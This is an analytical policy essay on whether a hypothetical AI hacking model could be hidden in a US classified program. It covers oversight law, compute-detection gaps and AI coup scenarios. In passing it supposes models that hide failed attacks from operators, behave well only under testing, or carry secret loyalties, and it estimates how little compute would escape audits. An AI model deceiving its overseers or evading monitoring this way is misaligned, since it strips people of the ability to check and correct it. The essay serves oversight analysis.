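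- **A directive or an official statement.** An instruction on how SAP staff may use AI models would be strong evidence that some of them do, because departments seldom write detailed rules for tools nobody has. It wouldn't show whether they were summarizing memos or designing weapons.

Even the best of these would leave out the most important facts. A model that drafts reports for LANTERN's managers and a model that the government secretly trained to attack computer networks could both appear as "AI" on a "SAP network". The difference would matter a great deal to an overseer, and would show up in the computing budget and the staff list long before it appeared in a job notice.

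An unacknowledged SAP is a different matter, because its managers can hide its money under a dull name and recruit people privately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government is running an unacknowledged SAP on frontier AI, and that a thorough search of public records would uncover such a program 2 percent of the time (both numbers are invented). If the search found nothing, the chance would fall only to 29.6 percent:

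(0.30 × 0.98) ÷ (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70) ≈ 0.296

The same search would be much more informative about an acknowledged program, which might leave a trace half the time. Finding nothing would then lower the probability from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

Public records can show that AI is on classified networks, and a single careless job notice could show that it is in a special access program. But searching these records can't rule out an unacknowledged program, because the people running one would be required to keep it out of every record the public can search.

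## Applying the rules: who would be told of a compartmented AI program

The White House's 2009 order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or commissions. An AI model or research outside those categories can't go into a special access program (SAP).

### What the government can classify

Most of what frontier AI companies know fails the test, even if it matters to national security, because they developed it with their own staff, money and computers. Under the order, contractors who produce something they think needs classification must protect it and send it to the right agency, which has 30 days to decide. But the agency still has to apply the ordinary conditions, so a government contract for one project doesn't make the rest of a company's research eligible for classification.

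Suppose instead that the Pentagon contracts with the company to train a version of its best model that can break into foreign military networks (call this hypothetical model PADLOCK). Because the company would be making PADLOCK for the government, an authorized official could classify its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and its test results. The company would still own the commercial model that PADLOCK was based on.

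Government testing falls in between. When the NSA tests a company's unreleased model, the government produces the scores, so it can classify them. A government lawyer might also argue that the copy on the NSA's servers is under government "control", a word the order doesn't define. But it is hard to see how control of that copy would extend to the original in the company's data center.

The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not "clearly related to the national security", or classifying anything to restrain competition. The research rule might protect a government-funded university paper on why large models learn some skills suddenly, but it would not stop officials from classifying PADLOCK. Officials who seriously doubt that something needs classification are supposed to leave it unclassified, but nobody can enforce that rule in court.

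Two older laws reach further into private work. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can issue a secrecy order blocking disclosure of a patent application even if it neither owns nor controls the invention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention secrecy 2011*. The Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, none of them on private inventors, down from 25 the year before. An AI company can easily avoid the law by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

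The Atomic Energy Act makes certain information about nuclear weapons "restricted data", which is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whether or not anyone files an application. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating restricted data, even if it pieced the explanation together from public sources. If users could extract the design from a model whose weights anyone can download, the weights themselves might be secret.

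Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Its author had worked from interviews and public information. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The act also covers only nuclear information, so a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks wouldn't make it secret under the act.

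Congress could write a similar law for AI research. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think this would be sound policy but expect it to be hard to defend in court. A ban on publishing private research would be a prior restraint, which courts allow only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher thought the government would need hard evidence of this and didn't see any in 2025. The cryptographic weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 might give the government a better case, at least for keeping a method of attack secret. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so officials might find it easier to restrict a model than a paper explaining how it works.

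Officials can restrict a private model without classifying it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) lists export controls among the most promising powers over private AI and puts the Atomic Energy Act in a less promising group. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The order was drastic, but it happened in public and customers could complain about it.

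### One model under six kinds of secrecy

What Congress hears about PADLOCK would depend heavily on where officials put it. The last row of the table covers the case where the company builds a model with the same abilities for itself and keeps it secret.

| Case | Who approves | Who in Congress hears | When | Reviewers who need separate admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Pentagon SAP | Deputy Secretary of Defense if PADLOCK is "new and novel" or needs an umbrella; otherwise SAPCO's director can approve a compartment | Defense committees | 30 days before it starts, though the Pentagon's instruction states the wait only for umbrellas | Company safety staff, outside evaluators, CAISI, GAO |
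| Addition to an existing SAP | SAPCO's director, if the working group agrees | Defense committees, probably | After the decision, with no wait | The same people, unless they are already on that SAP's list |
| Waived SAP | The same officials as for a new SAP; the Secretary of Defense also waives normal reporting | Leaders and a few staff of the defense committees | 30 days before it starts, on the statute's plain words | The same people, plus most committee members and staff |
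| CAP | Director of National Intelligence or the principal deputy | Intelligence and Appropriations committees; four congressional leaders | Before it starts, with no wait; then briefings twice a year | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know; everyone not listed, if access is by name |
| Program the President directs outside the departments | The President | Four congressional leaders | 30 days before it starts, with a briefing before any spending | Everyone the White House hasn't chosen |
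| Company secrecy, with no government program | Company executives | Nobody | Never, under these laws | Outsiders need the company's consent but no clearance |

A new SAP gives the defense committees time to object, but the first notice might not contain much. Title 10 § 119 of the U.S. Code doesn't list what the notice has to include. A paragraph about "an AI tool for cyber operations" might be enough, and nobody would have to tell a legislator whether PADLOCK had ever attacked the wrong network in a test.

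Adding PADLOCK to an existing SAP would attract even less attention. If the Pentagon already had a SAP for cyber weapons, SAPCO's director could put the model there without necessarily asking the Deputy Secretary. If the director decided alone, it is unclear whether SAPCO would have to notify the defense committees, because the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction lists that notice among the steps that follow a decision by the Deputy Secretary. SAPCO may well notify them anyway. A model that invents its own attacks also ought to count as "new and novel", in which case the decision would go to the Deputy Secretary.

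Upgrades are harder to deal with. A submarine sensor that officials approve in 2026 will probably be much the same in 2029, but by then the company may have replaced PADLOCK's underlying model several times. The first version might find weak passwords, and the fifth might plan and run a whole campaign. Officials could treat each upgrade as an addition to the SAP or as no change. Pentagon review groups examine changes in a SAP's scope, so an upgrade may be reviewed only if someone decides that a much more capable model has a wider scope. The committees could ask the Pentagon to notify them whenever a new version passes some agreed test of ability, but the present rules don't require this.

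Officials would also have some room to choose between a SAP and a CAP. CAPs cover intelligence but not military operations, and the same model could do both. In one night, PADLOCK could copy an admiral's email, which is intelligence, and turn off the radar on his ship, which is a military operation. The choice of label would determine whether the intelligence committees or the armed services committees were entitled to the first notice.

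A CAP has one clear advantage for overseers, which is that the U.S. Code requires twice-yearly briefings to the committees. If PADLOCK's requirements had included reliability, the committees could ask for evidence of it at those briefings.

The President could instead have White House staff run PADLOCK with the company, but the staff would need a lot of computing power and would be tempted to use the NSA's. As more of the work moved to the NSA, officials could more easily argue that the U.S. Code's rule on presidential programs no longer applied, because that rule excludes intelligence agencies.

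### The reviewers left outside

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary isn't among the officials who may create a SAP. Unless the President gave Commerce that power, CAISI's testers could examine PADLOCK only with another department's permission. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense would have to approve sharing the program with CAISI, unless they had delegated that decision. The Deputy Secretary or SAPCO's director would then have to approve each tester.

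CAISI has also had a small part in recent national security policy. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the officials who set up the classified cyber tests only had to consult Commerce. President Donald Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his policy on AI for national security, to 15 officials, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. Days after the order, news emerged that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*.

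The company's safety staff would have a better chance of being told, because the Pentagon can admit contractors whose work on the contract requires it. For some SAPs, officials also consider whether a person could help related programs work together, but they don't consider this for "Strategic Enabler" SAPs. If PADLOCK were one of those, a researcher who wanted to compare how it and other secret models deceive their testers would have a much weaker case for access. Foreign nationals normally need approval from the Deputy Secretary or SAPCO's director, which is a serious obstacle for companies that recruit researchers internationally. An outside evaluation group would probably need its own contract, which nobody would be required to offer.

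Safety staff who were given access would have less power than they have over a commercial product. Under the 2026 memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An engineer who discovered that PADLOCK was hiding failed attacks from its operators could report this but couldn't shut the model down. The Pentagon has a good reason for the rule, since a vendor shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But the rule makes it more important that somebody in the government understands the engineer's report.

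The public could lose some protection too. PADLOCK would probably share many weaknesses with the commercial model it came from. Suppose a tester on the program finds a phrase that makes both models ignore their safety training. Officials could classify the discovery because the tester made it for the government, and the team that maintains the public model might never hear of it. Under the 2009 order, the tester could challenge the classification, appeal to a panel, and be protected against retaliation. This right is useful, but only people with access can use it, and the flaw would remain in the public product during the dispute.

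PADLOCK would probably still be tested. The 2026 memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". The NSA could test the model well, but it is part of the Pentagon, so for a Pentagon SAP, the department that wanted the model might also be the one testing it.

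Law professor Ashley Deeks calls the combination of secret programs and opaque AI a "double black box". Patel (2025), reviewing her book on the subject, found that it amply demonstrated the problem. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks recommends relying heavily on Congress, courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers, and adding less traditional checks. Carnegie Mellon University reports that these include foreign allies, technology companies and states, which she thinks can "sometimes see behind a curtain of secrecy".

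Her list makes sense for classified work in general, but a SAP would keep out most of these people until someone admitted them. Government lawyers are among the most likely to be admitted. The Pentagon normally requires a written legal review before it assigns a SAP weapon to its regional commanders for planning. But Deeks argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that AI tools shift power from agency lawyers to engineers. PADLOCK's lawyers would depend on engineers to explain what PADLOCK did, and the lawyer who defended Stellar Wind misdescribed a much simpler system.

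### State laws

State AI laws would do little to help PADLOCK's critics. California's Senate Bill 53, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects certain employees who report dangers to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. But developers may redact their published documents to protect national security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The company would still have to send California its reports on the commercial model.

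Even a state law without these exceptions couldn't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. Under the 2009 order, a contractor's employee who discloses classified information to an unauthorized person can lose access to such information, and may also face prosecution. A state can forbid the company from firing that employee but can't restore a federal clearance. The Pentagon's table of who approves access to SAPs has an entry for foreign nationals but none for state officials. A worried employee would do better to approach a federal inspector general who already had access to the program.

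Another problem for state laws on nuclear risks, according to Zhang and Henderson, is that the Atomic Energy Act may already give the federal government exclusive control over dangerous nuclear information. If so, the Act could have overridden parts of Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made AI developers liable for mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to rule on the question.

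### SAP secrecy and company secrecy

Someone who worries about secret AI might still prefer a SAP to a company working alone. A SAP needs a formal finding, a yearly review and some notice to Congress, and an official can face sanctions for creating one that breaks the rules. A company training the same model for itself could skip all of this.

The government's voluntary tests fill only part of that gap. According to the America First Policy Institute, the administration set them up in response to AI companies' practice of giving selected partners early access to powerful models. This helps explain why the tests depend on release dates, which a model kept inside the company doesn't have. Semafor reported that the White House doesn't plan to publish details of the testing framework, and its columnist thought the government didn't have much of a method to hide yet.

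A company's secrecy can also serve the government. If NSA officials privately ask a company to hold back a model, they create no program they have to report. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and allow court review whenever the executive branch restricts a model. Such a law would cover a formal order, but officials could argue that it didn't cover an informal request.

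On the other hand, a company's secrets are easier to expose. An employee who leaks them may be fired or sued, whereas someone who leaks information about a SAP may go to prison. A congressional committee can subpoena the company's records without asking the Pentagon which members may read them. The company can also bring in CAISI or an outside evaluator on short notice, without anyone needing a clearance.

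The effect of moving a model into a SAP depends on how open the company was before. If its executives had told nobody, an ordinary SAP would probably improve oversight, because more than a hundred members of the defense committees could have access. If the company had published its test results and let outsiders examine the model, the SAP would replace many knowledgeable critics with legislators who mostly know less about AI. A waived SAP would be worse still, since at most 12 legislators would normally hear about it.

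The Pentagon could avoid much of this loss by admitting a few CAISI testers and the company's head of safety at the start. A few more people would add little risk of a leak, as with Stellar Wind's lawyers. The current rules allow this but leave the decision to the department that wants the model.

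## Cost estimates and scenario studies: could frontier AI work stay hidden?

The Pentagon could hide PADLOCK, the hypothetical hacking model, much more easily than it could hide the company that trained it. A frontier AI company uses so many chips and so much electricity that outsiders can find its buildings in satellite images. A small team adapting one of the company's models needs very few chips and little electricity, and if it worked in the company's data centers, nobody would be surprised to see them running.

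### Hiding a whole frontier project

OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A secret project on that scale would cost nearly half as much as the national and military intelligence budgets combined, which came to about $106 billion in fiscal year 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public disclosed long-term computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026).

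The chips would be hard to buy secretly. Researchers count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Broadcom, one of the few large suppliers, shipped about two million in the third quarter of 2026. If a government secretly took half of a quarter's output, customers waiting for their orders would want to know where the chips had gone.

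The buildings are even harder to hide. The largest AI site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI found that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), which is long enough for satellites to photograph the work.

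Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centers. They look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories don't have. The diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, which may give the owner's name and the number of buildings. The researchers also use the cooling equipment to estimate roughly how much power the computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Their estimates of computing power capacity are usually less precise, but about 80 percent of them should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

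This method has large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 46 percent of the world's AI computing, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Even when researchers measure a building correctly, they often can't tell who is using it, because AI companies rent much of their computing and keep the arrangements secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one tool among several for checking future AI agreements, which seems about right. A foreign intelligence service with better satellites could find more sites, but its images would still show only the outside of the buildings.

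So a government probably couldn't hide a gigawatt data center, but it might hide what the data center was for.

### How the Manhattan Project stayed secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did much the same thing. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion (roughly $35 billion in today's money), and it employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about as much ($38 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate) but needs far fewer people to run it.

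Officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding in other Army budget requests, and hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending began asking about the project's plants, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop. Stimson briefed seven of the 531 members of Congress, three House leaders in February 1944 and four senators that June.

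The Army hid the purpose of the plants but not the plants themselves. Tens of thousands of people moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a town that had not existed before the project. Most never learned that they were helping to make a bomb, because the Army told them only what their jobs required.

The Manhattan Project was hidden much better from Congress than from the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and guessed that the research had become secret. Spies inside the project later sent Moscow details of the bomb's design. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had authorized access to the information he stole because he needed it for his work.

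A government that tried this today would lack some of the Army's advantages. The project was a tiny part of an enormous war budget, newspapers cooperated with the censors, and there was no commercial satellite imagery. In most cases, the reporting laws would also require notice to far more than seven legislators. But a secret data center would be easier to pass off as ordinary than a uranium plant in Tennessee was in 1943, because companies now routinely build huge data centers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 tracked sites as of September 2026, so one more would not look strange. Frontier companies also already publish little about their best methods, so secrecy would cause a less noticeable drop in publications than the one Flyorov spotted.

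### A small team inside a known company

Suppose PADLOCK's team works inside a company with a million H100-equivalents. The team would need few of them, as a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, helps to show. In December 2026, he published some of Anthropic's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, he also wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

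By Epoch AI's method, one H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that training gets 40 percent of that in practice and lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 16,000

The table applies the same calculation to four jobs. It assumes that adapting an existing model takes 5 percent of the original training, that PADLOCK's operators use 2,000 chips to run it, and that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment.

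| Job | Operations | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power | Share of the company's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing model | 5 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.2 MW | 0.08% |
| Run the adapted model | Depends on use | 2,000 | 3 MW | 0.2% |
| Train a new model | 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 24 MW | 1.6% |
| Train a model three times as costly | 3 × 10²⁶ | 49,000 | 73 MW | 4.9% |

All four jobs draw less than 100 megawatts, the level below which Epoch AI's researchers start to miss sites. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest known training run above that level. The 16,000 chips are only a fifth of the 80,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at the largest single site in August 2024.

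These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some companies train with more precise arithmetic that runs at half the speed, which would double the number of chips needed. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Kaplan's disclosure in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guessed that one generation of Claude Opus had used about 25,000 H100s. He also pointed out that a statement about "most" models allows for the largest ones to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is why the table has a fourth row.

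The cost is modest too. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $70 million. That is consistent with what Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI cites. A $70 million contract would be hard to find in accounts of that size.

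A team that started from nothing would need much more computing. At the three companies for which Epoch AI could make an estimate, final training runs accounted for less than half of the computing used for research, and experiments and other work accounted for the rest. PADLOCK's team could skip most of the experiments because the company has already done them.

The team might not need to train a new model to get a much more capable one. Kaplan compared three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, that were almost equally good at predicting text before their later training. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. Most of the difference presumably came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and software rewards its successes. That kind of training can take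 a lot of computing power, so 5 percent may be too low for PADLOCK. Even at 50 percent, PADLOCK would take only 8,000 chips, or 0.8 percent of the company's total.

### Would an audit find it?

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and let an independent auditor check a public summary. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's computing, every job in the table would fit within the error, and an honest and competent audit could miss PADLOCK. This is a minor criticism, because they designed the audits to show whether a company had slowed its research as a whole.

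Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training have the same weakness. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June. The lower threshold would cover a new PADLOCK but not the adaptation in the table's first row, unless the law also counted the training of the original model.

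The LessWrong discussion was about secret projects in general. backslashN thought Kaplan's figures were bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, since a small unmonitored group might be enough. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of one such agreement had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities require, and that the strongest models may need more than 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. The threshold does matter, but Nesov's reply is more reassuring about a rogue group that has to train its own model than about a team inside a frontier company, which can start with the strongest model available.

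### How few people would have to know

PADLOCK's team might have 15 researchers and engineers and 25 security officers, operators, lawyers and managers. Those 40 people would be 1 percent of a company of 4,000 (all these numbers are invented). The hundreds of people who built the original model wouldn't need to be read in, just as most workers at Oak Ridge weren't told about the bomb.

AI that does research could shorten the list. If AI agents let each researcher do the work of three, the program could need 5 researchers instead of 15. The whole team would shrink only from 40 to 30, because the program would still need its lawyers and guards, at least until AI takes over some of those jobs as well.

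It is unclear how close the companies are to this. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from early 2026, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. If PADLOCK's team could use all of that speedup to cut staff, it would need 9 or 10 researchers instead of 15. The estimate is now old. By October, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI, but heavy use doesn't show how many people the agents could replace.

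In November the evaluation group METR published a better-informed study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had a high level of access to Anthropic. The company let them publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

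A shorter list means fewer possible leaks, but it also removes people who might object. A researcher who thinks PADLOCK is breaking the law can go to an inspector general, while an AI agent doing the same work might follow whatever instructions it is given.

### What the scenario studies assume

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the best-known study of how a few people could misuse frontier AI, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have normally needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI could do their work, the coup's leaders wouldn't have to persuade them.

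Forethought's summary of the study, *AI-enabled coups*, describes three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could get sole access to the AI abilities needed for a coup. A SAP is most relevant to sole access, because its purpose is to keep other people out. It would also make a secret loyalty harder to find, since fewer testers could look for one.

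The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A model that was merely very good at hacking might help plotters, but they would still need soldiers. The argument also assumes that some people are willing to attempt a coup and that nobody stops them in time. These conditions are hard to meet, although AI is getting closer to the first.

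*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes something closer to a compartment. An invented company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and keeps its newest model for internal use. Only a small group at the company and a few dozen government officials know what the model can do. Chinese spies steal it anyway. The public finds out later, when an employee leaks a memo about signs that a newer model is deceiving the company. A small committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to slow down. Secrecy keeps the work from the public for months but not from a foreign government, which is roughly what happened with the Manhattan Project in the 1940s.

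The story's events depend on AI doing most AI research within a few years, and Dean and Larsen, two of its authors, still seem to expect that soon. In November 2026 they estimated that limiting companies' research on new capabilities to 15 percent of their computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid burst of progress driven by AI research) by about a year. They thought this probably wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over.

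In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of a national frontier AI project, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster. It might be fairly easy to hide the researchers, but not the cluster. He thought such a project was needed to keep the technology from China. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively opposed a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. They also weren't sure it would be more secure, since it would have more resources for security but would be a more tempting target.

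These studies can show that something is possible if their assumptions hold, and which safeguards would have to fail. They can't show how often it would happen, because nobody has a record of secret frontier AI programs to count. A vivid scenario can also seem more likely than it is. *AI 2027* contains dozens of events, and even if each were 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of 20 in a row happening would be only about 12 percent. However, many other chains of events could lead to similar endings.

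### The case for compartmenting frontier AI

The best reason to put PADLOCK behind an access list is that anyone who copied its weights would have the whole system. The thief would need perhaps 2,000 chips to run it and could start using it that week, whereas someone who stole the drawings of a fighter would still need a factory, years of practice and pilots. PADLOCK's owners couldn't get the copy back and might not know it had been made.

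Some findings are dangerous in the same way. Anyone who understands a method of breaking encryption can tell others how to use it, which is why officials and companies kept the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 to themselves. A short access list also reduces the number of people a spy can bribe or threaten.

But the company can protect the weights without hiding the model from people who could find its faults. It can let testers question PADLOCK without letting them copy it. It can also store the weights on machines that limit how much data leaves the building, and require two people to approve any transfer. These measures would give some protection even against a spy on the access list, like Fuchs, whom the list itself would do nothing to stop. They would also work if everyone knew that PADLOCK existed.

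Keeping a program's existence secret is harder to justify when the program is large. Rival governments would see the new data center, and if they couldn't find out what was in it, they might prepare for the worst. A small compartment avoids this problem because there is nothing for rivals to see, so keeping PADLOCK unacknowledged is easier to justify than doing the same for a national project.

### The case against

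The main practical objection is that mistakes would last longer. The A-12's cost reports and Stellar Wind's legal opinions both had faults that a newly admitted expert found quickly. PADLOCK's faults might be harder to find, because nobody fully understands how large models work and a model may behave well only during testing. A team of 40 that had spent two years on PADLOCK and depended on it for funding would be a poor choice as its only evaluator.

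Supporters of compartments can answer that the team could admit a few good testers. METR's work at Anthropic shows that this is possible, since outsiders saw the company's secrets and published their conclusions. METR also negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts, so readers could tell how much they weren't seeing. Testers in an unacknowledged SAP could not publish even that much, and their report would go to the officials who ran the program and perhaps to a few legislators.

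Compartmented work could also make public measurements of the company misleading. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its own risk assessment staff. That is a good plan for ordinary work, but if the company ran a compartment that excluded its risk staff, the evaluators would probably be excluded too, and they might certify the figures without knowing that anything was missing.

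The objection about power is more speculative but more serious. If PADLOCK could disable a country's communications, the people on its list could do things that nobody else could detect or resist. Davidson and colleagues are right that this danger grows as the list gets shorter and the AI gets better. But the Pentagon has many options between keeping PADLOCK with 40 people in one chain of command and giving it to thousands of strangers, any of whom could use it to attack a hospital. Without giving anyone else a copy of the weights, it could require approval from two departments before anyone used PADLOCK against a real network, and keep the logs with an office that doesn't report to the program's manager.
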